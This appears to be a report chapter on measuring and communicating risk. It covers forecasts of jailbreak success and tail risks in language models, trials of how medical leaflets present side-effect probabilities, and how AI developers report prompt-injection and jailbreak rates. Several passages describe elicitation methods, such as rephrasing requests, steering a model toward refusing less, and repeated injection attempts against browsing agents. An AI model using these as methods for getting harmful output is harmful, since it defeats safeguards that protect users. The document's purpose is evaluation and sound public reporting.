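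Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction, where *p* is the probability that the worst prompt works. Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts works 1 time in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 works 1 time in 1,000. Using natural logarithms, −log *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so the fraction is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, or a probability of about 1 in 180. For the worst of 100,000, it is about 1 in 49. A developer who saw only refusals in a test of 1,000 prompts would have reason to expect that someone will eventually find a prompt that works quite often.

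Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 computer-generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

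If a forecast of 1% can be off by a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. A developer might reasonably release a model at 0.1% and hold it back at 10%. The forecasts tend to err on the safe side, as they were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The method has two more serious limits. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses the many other ways a model could convey the same information. A smaller experiment sampled full replies and searched them for a key word. Its forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts people will send after release. Attackers change their approach when one fails, so a forecast that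 is accurate for ordinary users could greatly underestimate the risk from attackers. Similarly, a trial in healthy volunteers can measure their risk precisely and still underestimate the risk to people who are ill.

### Measuring one-in-a-million probabilities

A developer who wants to use full replies first has to measure very small elicitation probabilities, which can take a huge number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why one sample isn't enough. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small models. With one reply per request and randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 random replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The safest model,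 Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even from a perfectly safe model. Olmo's result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, because even if all of Olmo's successes were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. The error rate could still be higher for the other models.

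Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by making an unsafe version of the model, altering its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They sample from this version and reduce the weight of each harmful reply according to how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. Each then counts as a thousandth of a reply, so the estimate for the original model is 0.2 in 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. This technique, importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can't use it on a model that a company keeps private.

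Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Another model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the most effective rephrasing. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical change, but ordinary users also phrase the same question in many ways. The elicitation probability of one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk across everyone who asks that question.

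### A million queries

Suppose that users send a model one million queries a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

About 37% of days would have no harmful outputs, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly equal to the expected number, which would make it 100% here instead of about 63%. That approximation is accurate only when the expected number is well below one.

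Someone who sends 20 of those queries has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful output. The company could expect about 365 harmful outputs a year, although almost none of its users would ever see one. With a billion queries a day, it could expect 1,000 harmful outputs daily, but the risk to someone who sends 20 would be the same.

This assumes that every query is equally risky. The same average of one harmful output a day could also occur if risk varied widely between queries.

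| Risk across one million queries | Expected harmful outputs | Aggregate risk | Worst-query risk | Queries above a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at one in a million | 1 | 63% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 100 at 1%, the rest at zero | 1 | 63% | 1% | 0 |
| Two at 50%, the rest at zero | 1 | 75% | 50% | 2 |
| One at 100%, the rest at zero | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

As with drug reactions counted per dose, the company can't tell from the daily total which row describes the model. To find out, it would have to repeat the failed query many times. The model will almost certainly give harmless replies if the first row describes it, but it will fail every time if the last row does, and anyone else who sends that query will get the harmful output too.

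## Randomised comparisons of formats for medical risks

A leaflet can describe a side effect that affects 4% of patients as "common", "4%", "4 in 100" or "1 in 25", or show it as a picture of 100 people with four coloured in. In a randomised comparison, researchers randomly assign each person to see one of these versions, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large and their answers differ, the format is probably the reason.

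### What the trials measure

Making Numbers Meaningful, a project at several American universities, reviewed 316 articles on how to communicate health probabilities to the public. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, write that the project found methods that help with some outcomes and do worse on others, but no best method.

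The outcome a trial measured therefore matters. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) sorted the research on single probabilities by outcome in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* and *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*. A "finding" in the table is one comparison of formats on one outcome, so a study can produce several.

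| What the researchers measured | Findings |
|---|---|
| How large or worrying the risk seemed | 282 |
| Finding or remembering a number | 91 |
| Which format people preferred | 86 |
| What people did or intended to do | 67 |
| Calculating with the numbers | 49 |
| Trust in the information | 16 |

Nearly half of these findings are about how large or worrying a risk seemed, rather than whether people judged it correctly. Suppose 4% of patients have a side effect. One format might raise people's average estimate from 2% to 4%, and another might raise it from 4% to 8%. Both formats increase perceived risk, but the second makes the average estimate less accurate.

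Readers can also remember a figure correctly and still misunderstand it. A patient who remembered "30 to 50%" from the fluoxetine warning, but thought it meant 30 to 50% of her own sexual encounters, would pass a recall test. None of the project's ten outcome categories covers whether readers understand what a percentage refers to.

People may also prefer a format that doesn't help them. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-person comparison of leaflets with and without a section of headlines. Participants liked the headlines but were no better at finding or understanding information with them.

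There is much weaker evidence that formats affect decisions than that they affect perceptions. For single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues found only three choices with moderate or strong evidence of an effect on what people do or intend to do: writing the risk as "1 in X", adding an anecdote, and whether to state the chance of harm or the chance of avoiding it. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of official rules for medicine leaflets and labels, and none showed directly that better information had reduced medication errors or harm from drugs.

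### Words and numbers

A European guideline recommends five labels for side effects, from "very rare" for fewer than 1 in 10,000 people to "very common" for more than 1 in 10. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002), a letter in *The Lancet*, reported four studies in which more than 750 people estimated the probability of a side effect from such labels and from numbers. The labels led to gross overestimates. The researchers recommended keeping the labels out of leaflets until someone had studied how patients taking the drugs understood the labels.

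Yang and colleagues describe a study of 120 patients taking statins. The table compares the patients' average estimates with those in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a later review of 33 studies, as summarised by Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine.

| Label | Official meaning | Statin patients' estimate from the label | Statin patients' estimate from the number | Average estimate from the label in the later review |
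|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% | 59% (range 34% to 70.5%) |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% | 10% (range 7% to 21%) |

Giving patients numbers greatly reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. A rare side effect affects at most 0.1% of people, so an average estimate of 2.1% is at least 21 times too high. Most patients may still have read the number correctly, because the average would also have been 2.1% if 96 patients in 100 had answered 0.1% and the other four had answered 50%.

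The statin patients and the people in the reviewed studies both overestimated the risk of side effects, but by different amounts. One likely reason is that studies ask about different side effects. In a national survey of 1,003 adults in England, published in 2017, people gave lower estimates for severe side effects than for mild ones with the same label.

The survey also suggests that five labels are too many. For mild side effects, 84.4% of people correctly thought "very common" meant more than 1 in 10, but 81.2% thought the same of "common". The survey had no comparison group that saw numbers, so it can't show how much numbers would have helped. Randomised trials are better evidence for that. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten trials and found that people systematically overestimated the risk of side effects when they saw the usual labels.

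Leaflets often print a label and a number together. In a trial with 339 people that Yang and colleagues describe, adding labels to numerical ranges raised people's estimates for every side effect of paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, and four of the increases were statistically significant. The label apparently still influences people when the number is next to it.

The ranges are also vague, since "up to 1 in 10" could mean 2% or 9%. A trial with 134 people compared ranges with exact frequencies for four side effects of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. Exact frequencies led to more accurate estimates for two of the four and for the overall chance of a side effect. In another trial, with 187 people, exact frequencies led to more accurate estimates than labels for two of four side effects, and people were more satisfied with the frequencies.

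### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

Once a leaflet uses numbers, it matters less whether they are percentages or simple frequencies. Ancker and colleagues discuss five moderately or highly credible findings from direct comparisons of the two formats, such as 10% against 10 in 100. None showed a difference in perceived risk.

The results for comprehension conflict. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people calculate the difference between two risks more easily from frequencies out of 100 or 1,000 than from percentages. But in a large trial by Woloshin and Schwartz, people answered questions about a table of a drug's benefits and harms better when it used percentages. The difference in tasks may explain this, since whole people may be easier to subtract and percentages may be easier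 to scan in a table with many entries. Smaller studies of recall have had conflicting results, so neither format is clearly easier to remember.

The format "1 in X" can make a risk seem larger or more worrying. Of 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues considered, 16 showed this effect, at least under some conditions, and six showed no effect. The size of the effect varies, and it may reverse for large risks. In an experiment reported in *From numerical to empathy*, when the probability was small, people who saw "1 in X" gave higher estimates than people who saw "X in 100", by 23.7 points on the study's measure of bias (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 42.8). When the probability was large, their estimates were 30.6 points lower.

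Two risks written as "1 in X" usually have different denominators, and the larger denominator means the smaller risk. Suppose 1 in 25 people have a headache on a drug and 1 in 40 have one on placebo. A reader has to convert these to 40 and 25 in 1,000 to see that 15 more people per 1,000 have a headache on the drug. People find it harder to pick the larger of two risks, or calculate the difference, when both are in "1 in X" form.

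Difficulty in comparing denominators can't explain why a single risk seems larger, though, because researchers had tested the effect by showing people one format and one probability at a time (Pighin, 2023). *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* cites an older review that reached the opposite conclusion, that "1 in 10" seems smaller than the same ratio in larger numbers. Some of the disagreement might arise because people who see 1 in 10 beside 10 in 100 can notice that the second has more victims.

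A newer experiment also seems to contradict the finding that percentages and frequencies produce the same perceived risk. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026) asked 244 people to imagine taking four invented medicines. For three of the four, people expected a higher personal risk after reading a frequency than after reading a percentage. The "1 in X" effect may explain part of this difference, because the side-effect frequencies were "1 in 10", "1 in 100" and so on. It can't explain all of it, because half the participants read the chance of *not* having the side effect, such as "9 in 10", and the effect of frequencies wasn't significantly different for them. When Kube and colleagues later compared "6 out of 10" with "60%" in a laboratory, people expected a slightly lower risk from the frequency, but that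 difference could easily be due to chance.

### Relative risks and the number needed to treat

A format that leaves out the baseline can also change how people see a drug's effect. In a 2011 Cochrane review, *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, Akl and colleagues pooled comparisons from 35 studies of patients, the public and health professionals. People who saw a relative risk reduction rated the benefit 0.41 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) larger than people who saw the absolute reduction did, and they were 0.66 standard deviations more persuaded. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means about three quarters of the people who saw the relative figure were more persuaded than the average person who saw the absolute one.

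Akl and colleagues found almost no average difference in how well people understood absolute and relative risk reductions. The confidence interval ran from 0.39 standard deviations in favour of the absolute reduction to 0.43 in favour of the relative one, so it doesn't rule out a moderate difference either way. "Understanding" also covers several tasks. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker report that people do basic calculations more accurately with absolute risks, while relative differences have a larger effect on how effective a treatment seems and what people intend to do. The same research could therefore support using relative figures to sell a drug and absolute figures to help patients understand it.

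Most of this evidence concerns benefits, and the bias may not be equally strong for harms.

Researchers have also tested showing people the excess risk, such as 2 percentage points, alongside the two absolute risks, such as 6% and 4%. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that adding the difference makes the risk seem smaller or less worrying. One highly credible study found no effect on perceived risk, but its participants had already seen each rate as both a percentage and a frequency, so the difference may have added little. Less worry would be reasonable if people had previously blamed the drug for every case.

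In the Cochrane review, people understood the number needed to treat less well than the absolute risk reduction, by 0.42 standard deviations, and the relative risk reduction, by 0.73. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence* describes a study in which 80% of people agreed that a drug was beneficial whatever number needed to treat they saw. A useful measure should help people see the difference between a drug that helps 1 person in 10 and one that helps 1 in 100. Some of the people who disagreed that the drug was beneficial had misinterpreted the number.

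These results are about treatment benefits, but the number needed to harm probably has the same problems. It is also a "1 in X" format, so two drugs with different numbers needed to harm have different denominators.

### Natural frequencies and repeated tests

Many researchers recommend "natural frequencies" for communicating risk, but the best evidence for them concerns the results of medical tests. Strictly speaking, natural frequencies are nested counts from one population. Akl and colleagues found that people understood them better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations, for diagnostic and screening tests. This doesn't show that a leaflet should replace "3%" with "3 in 100", which is only a simple frequency.

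Natural frequencies have limits even for test results. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared them with odds in a crossover trial of 167 medical students and 162 psychology students. Every student used both formats, in random order.

In the natural frequency version, 10 in 1,000 people have a virus. The test is positive for 8 of them and for 95 of the 990 people without the virus. To find the chance that someone with a positive test is infected, a student adds 8 and 95 to get 103 positive tests. Eight of these come from infected people, so the chance is 8 in 103, or about 8%.

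In the other version, the odds of infection start at 10 to 990, and a positive test multiplies them by eight, the test's likelihood ratio. The new odds are 80 to 990, or a chance of about 7%. This is slightly lower than in the first version because the researchers rounded the likelihood ratio down to a whole number.

The students then had to work out the chance of infection after a second positive test. With odds, they only had to multiply by eight again, giving 640 to 990, or about 39%. With natural frequencies, they first had to convert the test's results into rates of positive tests, which are 80% among infected people and 9.6% among uninfected people. They could then apply these rates to the 8 infected and 95 uninfected people who had tested positive once. About 6 infected and 9 uninfected people test positive again, so the chance is 6 in 15, or 40%.

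| Task | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Students did better with natural frequencies than with odds when the problem involved one test, but worse when it involved two. Of the 119 students who solved the first problem with natural frequencies, only 12 solved the second, compared with 29 of the 71 who solved the first with odds. Nested counts make the answer for one test easy to see, but they don't include the counts needed for a second test. Earlier studies had often supplied those counts, which reduced the two-test problem to a one-test problem.

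Familiarity with similar problems explains part of the advantage for one test, which was smaller among students who hadn't seen such problems before. There was no clear advantage among psychology students. Most students failed both tasks in either format, so the choice of format matters less than teaching people to do the calculation or giving them the answer.

The second calculation also assumes that the two tests are independent. If something in a person's blood causes a false positive, it may do so both times, and the chance of infection after two positive tests would be lower than 40%.

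### Icon arrays and drug fact boxes

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, usually 100 or 1,000, in which the symbols for people harmed are a different colour. The grid also shows the denominator, which should help readers who would otherwise notice only the number of people harmed.

A picture's effect on perceived risk depends on whether it includes the people who escape harm. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a risk seems smaller when shown as a full array of 100 symbols than as a percentage or frequency, although about half of the individual findings showed no difference. If an array shows only the four people harmed, the risk seems larger than when it is written as "4 in 100". Adding a full array to a number like "4 in 100" doesn't seem to change perceived risk. A designer could therefore make the same 4% seem larger or smaller without printing anything false.

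The evidence on comprehension is more favourable. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers helps people calculate the difference between two risks. One careful study found that people answered questions about a drug better with icon arrays than with text or a table. People also remember risks better when the icons look like human figures instead of blocks.

A Dutch trial found no such benefit. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024) showed women survival rates for three breast cancer treatments as an icon array, a bar graph or numbers in blocks of text. The women understood all three formats about equally well. The main difference from earlier studies may be the quality of the text. The researchers had developed the pictures with patients, and they gave each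 treatment its own block of text. The women could also look at the information while they answered, so they didn't need to remember a picture. Icon arrays may help mostly when the alternative is badly organised text.

In a second experiment, van Strien-Knippenberg and colleagues tested ways of presenting side effects. When the women saw pictures of the probabilities without a description of the side effects, those who had more difficulty with health information felt better informed than those who had less difficulty. People can feel informed without understanding the risks, particularly when the information leaves out how bad the side effects are and whether they go away.

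Drug fact boxes are meant to solve several of these problems at once. They are short tables that show how often good and bad outcomes happen with and without a drug. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested them in two trials published in 2009, with 231 and 219 American adults. Participants saw advertisements for two drugs, with either a fact box for each drug or the usual dense page of small print.

In the first trial, 68% of people with the fact boxes chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of people with the small print. The two drugs had similar side effects, so the more effective one was objectively the better choice. In the second trial, 72% of people with the boxes correctly stated how much a statin reduced absolute risk, compared with 9% of those without them.

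These effects are very large, and the first trial measured a choice as well as understanding, although nobody had to take the drug. But the small print didn't present the benefits in the same way, so the trials tested the combined effect of more useful content, clearer numbers and a better layout. Ancker and colleagues also note that people who read the dense text thought the risks were higher, but say we can't attribute this to the table alone.

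Woloshin and Schwartz's later trial kept the box and varied only the number format, so it is better evidence about percentages. When Mühlbauer and colleagues added instructions on how to read the table in a box, people became worse at finding single numbers but better at identifying differences between them. If the main aim is to show what a drug causes, the instructions may be worth adding.

### Framing and the side effects people feel

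Saying that 10% of patients get a fever gives the same information as saying that 90% don't. Researchers call the first negative framing and the second positive framing. If positive framing leads people to expect fewer side effects, they might also feel fewer, through the nocebo effect.

The three experiments by Kube and colleagues tested both steps. In the first, 244 people estimated their own risk from four invented medicines, and negative framing raised the estimates for three of them. For the most common side effect, which affected 10% of patients, framing explained about 10% of the variation in estimates that remained after the analysis accounted for other factors. Framing explained less as the stated risk fell, and its effect wasn't significant at 1 in 10,000. That last result doesn't mean much, because people could answer only in whole percentages and so couldn't write 0.01%.

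In the second experiment, Kube and colleagues gave 179 people a real cream with no painkiller in it, and told them that it relieved pain and might cause itching. Each person heard the risk described in one of four ways: itching occurs in 25% of people, occurs in 1 in 4, does *not* occur in 75%, or does *not* occur in 3 in 4. People who heard that it occurs in "1 in 4" expected a 38% chance of itching on average, compared with 28 to 30% in the other groups, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Only 10.6% of people reported any itching shortly after using the cream, and the wording made no significant difference to this.

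In the third experiment, Kube and colleagues raised the stated risk to 60% and added a control group that heard nothing about itching. The 110 participants estimated their chance of itching at an average of 51% if they heard "60%", 42% if they heard "6 out of 10" and 25% if they were in the control group. But the groups that expected more itching didn't report significantly more of it. Overall, 17.3% of participants reported itching.

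The warning changed what people expected but did not measurably change what they felt. The cream produced no nocebo effect for the framing to increase or reduce, so this result doesn't rule out that framing can affect side effects. Creams usually soothe itching, and the participants were mostly healthy students who probably didn't itch beforehand, so they had little to attribute to the cream.

Yang and colleagues describe a placebo trial with a different result. In that trial, 54.5% of people attributed symptoms to an inactive tablet after standard negative framing, compared with 39.2% after positive framing. The published odds ratio is 0.66 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.93). The two percentages alone give about 0.54, so the researchers may have adjusted the published ratio for other factors.

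The choice of symptom could explain the conflict. Most people occasionally have a headache or feel tired and can easily blame a tablet, whereas the cream had to produce one particular sensation within a short experiment. The outcomes also differ. People can attribute more symptoms to a tablet without having more symptoms, so the framing may have changed only what they thought caused their symptoms.

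Kube and colleagues also suggest that their positive wording wasn't very positive. "Itching does not occur in 3 out of 4 people" still draws attention to itching. A doctor could instead say that itching is possible but that three out of four people don't get it, which mentions both the risk and the chance of avoiding it, and keeps the denominator.

### Personalised estimates and uncertainty

A doctor can give a patient an estimate from a risk calculator instead of a trial's overall rate. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* cites guidance that recommends letting patients view probabilities based on their own situation.

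"Heart age" calculators express a personal risk estimate as an age, telling a 50-year-old, for example, that her heart disease risk is typical of someone aged 60. In a study by Bonner and colleagues, people given their heart age remembered the result better after two weeks than people given a percentage. They also thought their risk was higher and had stronger feelings about it. Another comparison found no difference in perceived risk or feelings. Bonner and colleagues had also told people the gap between their heart age and their real age, which may have made the bad news more noticeable.

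A figure can be memorable without being informative. A 40-year-old with a heart age of 50 may still have a low chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and she can't learn that chance from her heart age. This may not matter if the aim is to persuade her to exercise, but she needs the absolute risk if she is deciding whether to take a drug for life.

Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that showing patients the population average beside their personal estimate may not affect how well they remember the estimate. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary from the same project, concludes that there is too little evidence to support these formats.

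There is even less evidence on whether showing uncertainty helps. Of the findings on single probabilities, 34 concern ways of representing uncertainty. Nineteen of these were about how large or worrying the risk seemed, five about trust, three about recall, and only one about a decision or an intention. This is too little evidence to tell whether showing a range leads people to choose better treatments.

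Patients could also misread a range. If a doctor says "between 4% and 16%", a patient may think that some patients have a 4% risk and others 16%, when the doctor means that different risk models give different answers for her. Still, when models disagree as widely as those that Pate and colleagues compared, the doctor should tell her and explain what the range means, even if no trial has shown that this improves patients' decisions.

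Leaving out unnecessary decimals is easier to defend. In large experiments by Witteman and colleagues, people recalled whole percentages best and did worse with each extra digit, up to three decimal places. Extra digits also made the risk seem larger, though the effect didn't increase steadily. When a personal estimate could be wrong by several percentage points, "about 10%" is easier to remember than "10.455%" and doesn't suggest precision the estimate lacks.

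### A group's rate and the reader's own risk

Very few of these studies test whether people distinguish a group's rate from their own risk. Most ask for a single estimate, and often the question could refer to either. If a patient reads in a leaflet that 4% of people get a headache and says the probability is 10%, she may have misread the leaflet, or she may have read it correctly and remembered that she gets headaches easily.

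The English survey asked people how many out of 10,000 patients would have a side effect, a question that clearly refers to the group. A companion report on the same survey found that 45.0% of people considered a "common" side effect likely or very likely, although 81.2% had thought "common" meant more than 1 in 10 when the effect was mild. These answers don't conflict, because someone who thinks 2 in 10 patients have a side effect can reasonably consider it unlikely. But the answers don't show whether people used the group's rate to judge their own chances or just reacted to the word.

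Kube and colleagues came closer in their first experiment, where they told participants that the figures were averages, that personal factors could change the risk, and that they should use their own reasoning. Participants then gave personal estimates well above the stated rates. Since everybody received the same explanation, the experiment can't show whether it helped people understand the difference between average and personal risk or encouraged them to guess. They also didn't ask participants what they thought the rate was for other people.

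*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design patient decision aids, recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". For now, this advice to name the group rests more on the ambiguity of the second wording than on trials comparing the two. The Berlin survey about fluoxetine showed that many older people supply the wrong unit when a sentence leaves it out. But a patient can understand that the recommended sentence refers to people with pre-diabetes and still not know whether her own risk is the same as the group's average.

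A trial could test this directly by asking participants for the group's rate, their own risk, and the reason for any difference. Researchers would also tell some of them, chosen at random, something relevant about themselves, such as that they had already taken the drug several times without a reaction. If these participants understood the distinction between the group's rate and their own risk, they would lower their estimate of their own risk but not of the group's rate. Participants who had learned nothing that set them apart should give the same number for both.

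## Reporting formats for AI harm rates

AI developers and official testers publish safety results in at least six formats: a single percentage, success rates for different numbers of attempts, scores on challenge sets, grades, the time an expert needs to break a system, and plain counts. We can work out what each figure means from how testers calculated it. We base predictions about how readers will understand it mostly on medical research, because the experiments in the previous section tested leaflets and treatment choices, not attack rates or safety grades.

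### A single percentage

The VentureBeat headline *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* is a typical example of the single-percentage format. In a browser test, 31.5% of attempted prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off, and 0.5% succeeded with them on. Because the headline says "of the time," a reader could easily think that attackers control the agent for nearly a third of the hours it runs, which is the mistake many Europeans made about the rain forecast.

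The table adds several other injection rates for Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 and its later card for Opus 5. In every row, the model had extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.8 | What the percentage counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prize contest for human attackers | Unique attacks that contestants submitted | 0.19% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Single attempts | 0.5% |
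| Coding | Attempts by an automated attacker | 7.03% |
| Operating a computer | Attempts by an automated attacker | 7.14% |
| Browsing the web | Attempts by an automated attacker | 31.5% |
| Coding | Scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked | 57.5% |

A journalist could truthfully put any of these figures in a headline, and the highest is about 300 times the lowest. A single percentage works better for comparing models on one test. In the browser test, for example, the rate fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

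A rate of zero invites the opposite mistake, as in The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection.

### Success by number of attempts

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives two rates for its coding and computer-use tests, one for an attacker with a single attempt and one for an attacker with 200. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker hides instructions in the screen content shown to the model and refines them as it goes. These are the results with extended reasoning on.

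| Model | Safeguards | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 17.3% | 64.3% |

The 200-attempt rate shows that 17.8% is not the risk from a persistent attacker. It also changes how the models and safeguards compare. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 looks clearly safer than Opus 4.5 on one attempt, but the two models tie within 200 attempts. Safeguards cut Opus 4.6's one-attempt rate by 45% but its 200-attempt rate by only 27%.

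VentureBeat wrote that "by the 200th attempt, the breach rate hits 78.6%". This figure is the share of the attacker's goals for which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, including goals reached on the first try. The wording could suggest, wrongly, that the 200th attempt has a 78.6% chance of working. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached virtually every goal within 200 attempts. About a fifth of the goals were never reached, so some must have been much harder than others.

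The test was also small, which the percentages don't show. All the 200-attempt rates in the table are multiples of 1/14, and Anthropic's later card for Opus 5 describes a computer-use test with 14 scenarios. The 78.6% is therefore probably 11 out of 14, with the safeguards protecting three more scenarios. The 14 weren't a random sample of real situations, but even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% would run from about 49% to 95%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the scenarios were simplified and the attacker had been optimised against Claude.

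The Opus 5 card uses a different format. It gives the share of all attempts that succeeded beside a count of scenarios, such as 0.54% and 1 of 14. This is an improvement because readers can see the size of the test and won't mistake one unit for the other. But they can't work out the risk from an attacker who gives up after ten tries. Developers could solve this by adding a column for ten attempts.

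### Scores on challenge sets

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model. In one test, which used conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the August version gave an acceptable reply 27.3% of the time and the October version 92.6%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. It later gave the same warning for GPT-6 Astra.

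Without that warning, readers might conclude that in August ChatGPT was failing nearly three quarters of its users with psychosis. Suppose that neither version fails except in conversations as hard as those in the test. With the same test scores, the real failure rates would be 0.73% in August and 0.07% in October if one in 100 real conversations of this kind were that hard, and 36% and 3.7% if half were.

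The warning therefore prevents a bad inference but doesn't provide a better one. OpenAI put it in the text before the table, so anyone who copies only the scores loses it. The table lists scores of 0.273 and 0.926, where higher is better. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI also reports resistance to prompt injection this way, while Anthropic reports attack success rates, where lower is better. To compare the companies, readers have to subtract one company's figures from 1.

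### Grades relative to a reference model

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports a grade instead of a percentage. Its AILuminate safety test sends chat systems 12,000 unpublished prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, and automated evaluators flag replies that violate its standard. The grade mostly depends on how the system compares with a reference system.

| Grade | Violating replies |
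|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of replies |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines the reference as a composite of the two safest "accessible" systems, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that anyone can download. "Good" means competitive with the current state of the art.

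In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons described the grades as something "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". They make it harder to mistake a test result for a user's personal risk, because "Very Good" doesn't look like a probability. But every grade except the top one is a relative risk without its baseline, which is the reference system's rate of violating replies. If the reference system gives violating replies to 2% of prompts, a "Very Good" system could do so for up to 1%, or 120 of the 12,000. If the reference rate is 10%, a "Very Good" system could give up to 600, a difference that would probably matter to someone choosing a chatbot for a school. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference, an unchanged system's grade could also fall.

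The medical evidence on verbal labels is only a rough guide to how people will interpret a grade such as "Good". Patients greatly overestimated the risk of side effects described as "common" on a drug leaflet, whereas "Good" seems more likely to reassure people too much. Readers may also understand five ordered grades better than the words for side effects, because the grades are more like school marks.

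MLCommons requires companies that advertise a grade to name the system, the language, the benchmark and its version, and the date they looked up the result. These rules are sensible, particularly because the test covers only single prompts and replies. They would be better if companies also had to report the percentage of violating replies for both the system and the reference.

MLCommons has also drafted a jailbreak benchmark that measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack. This resembles an excess risk, with the system's behaviour without a jailbreak as the baseline. Readers need the baseline figure too, because a system that already answers most harmful requests can't get much worse.

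### Expert time to a jailbreak

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long its specialists took to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. They found one in every system they tested, so a table of successes and failures would show no progress. But the time and effort they needed varied widely. For biological misuse, one system took 10 minutes to break, while another released six months later took over seven hours.

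The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the increase from ten minutes to seven hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right (the ratio is 42), but the comparison covers only two systems and the most heavily defended kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, contrasted five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. A reader who treats the 40-fold figure as a general trend would be far too optimistic about requests outside biology.

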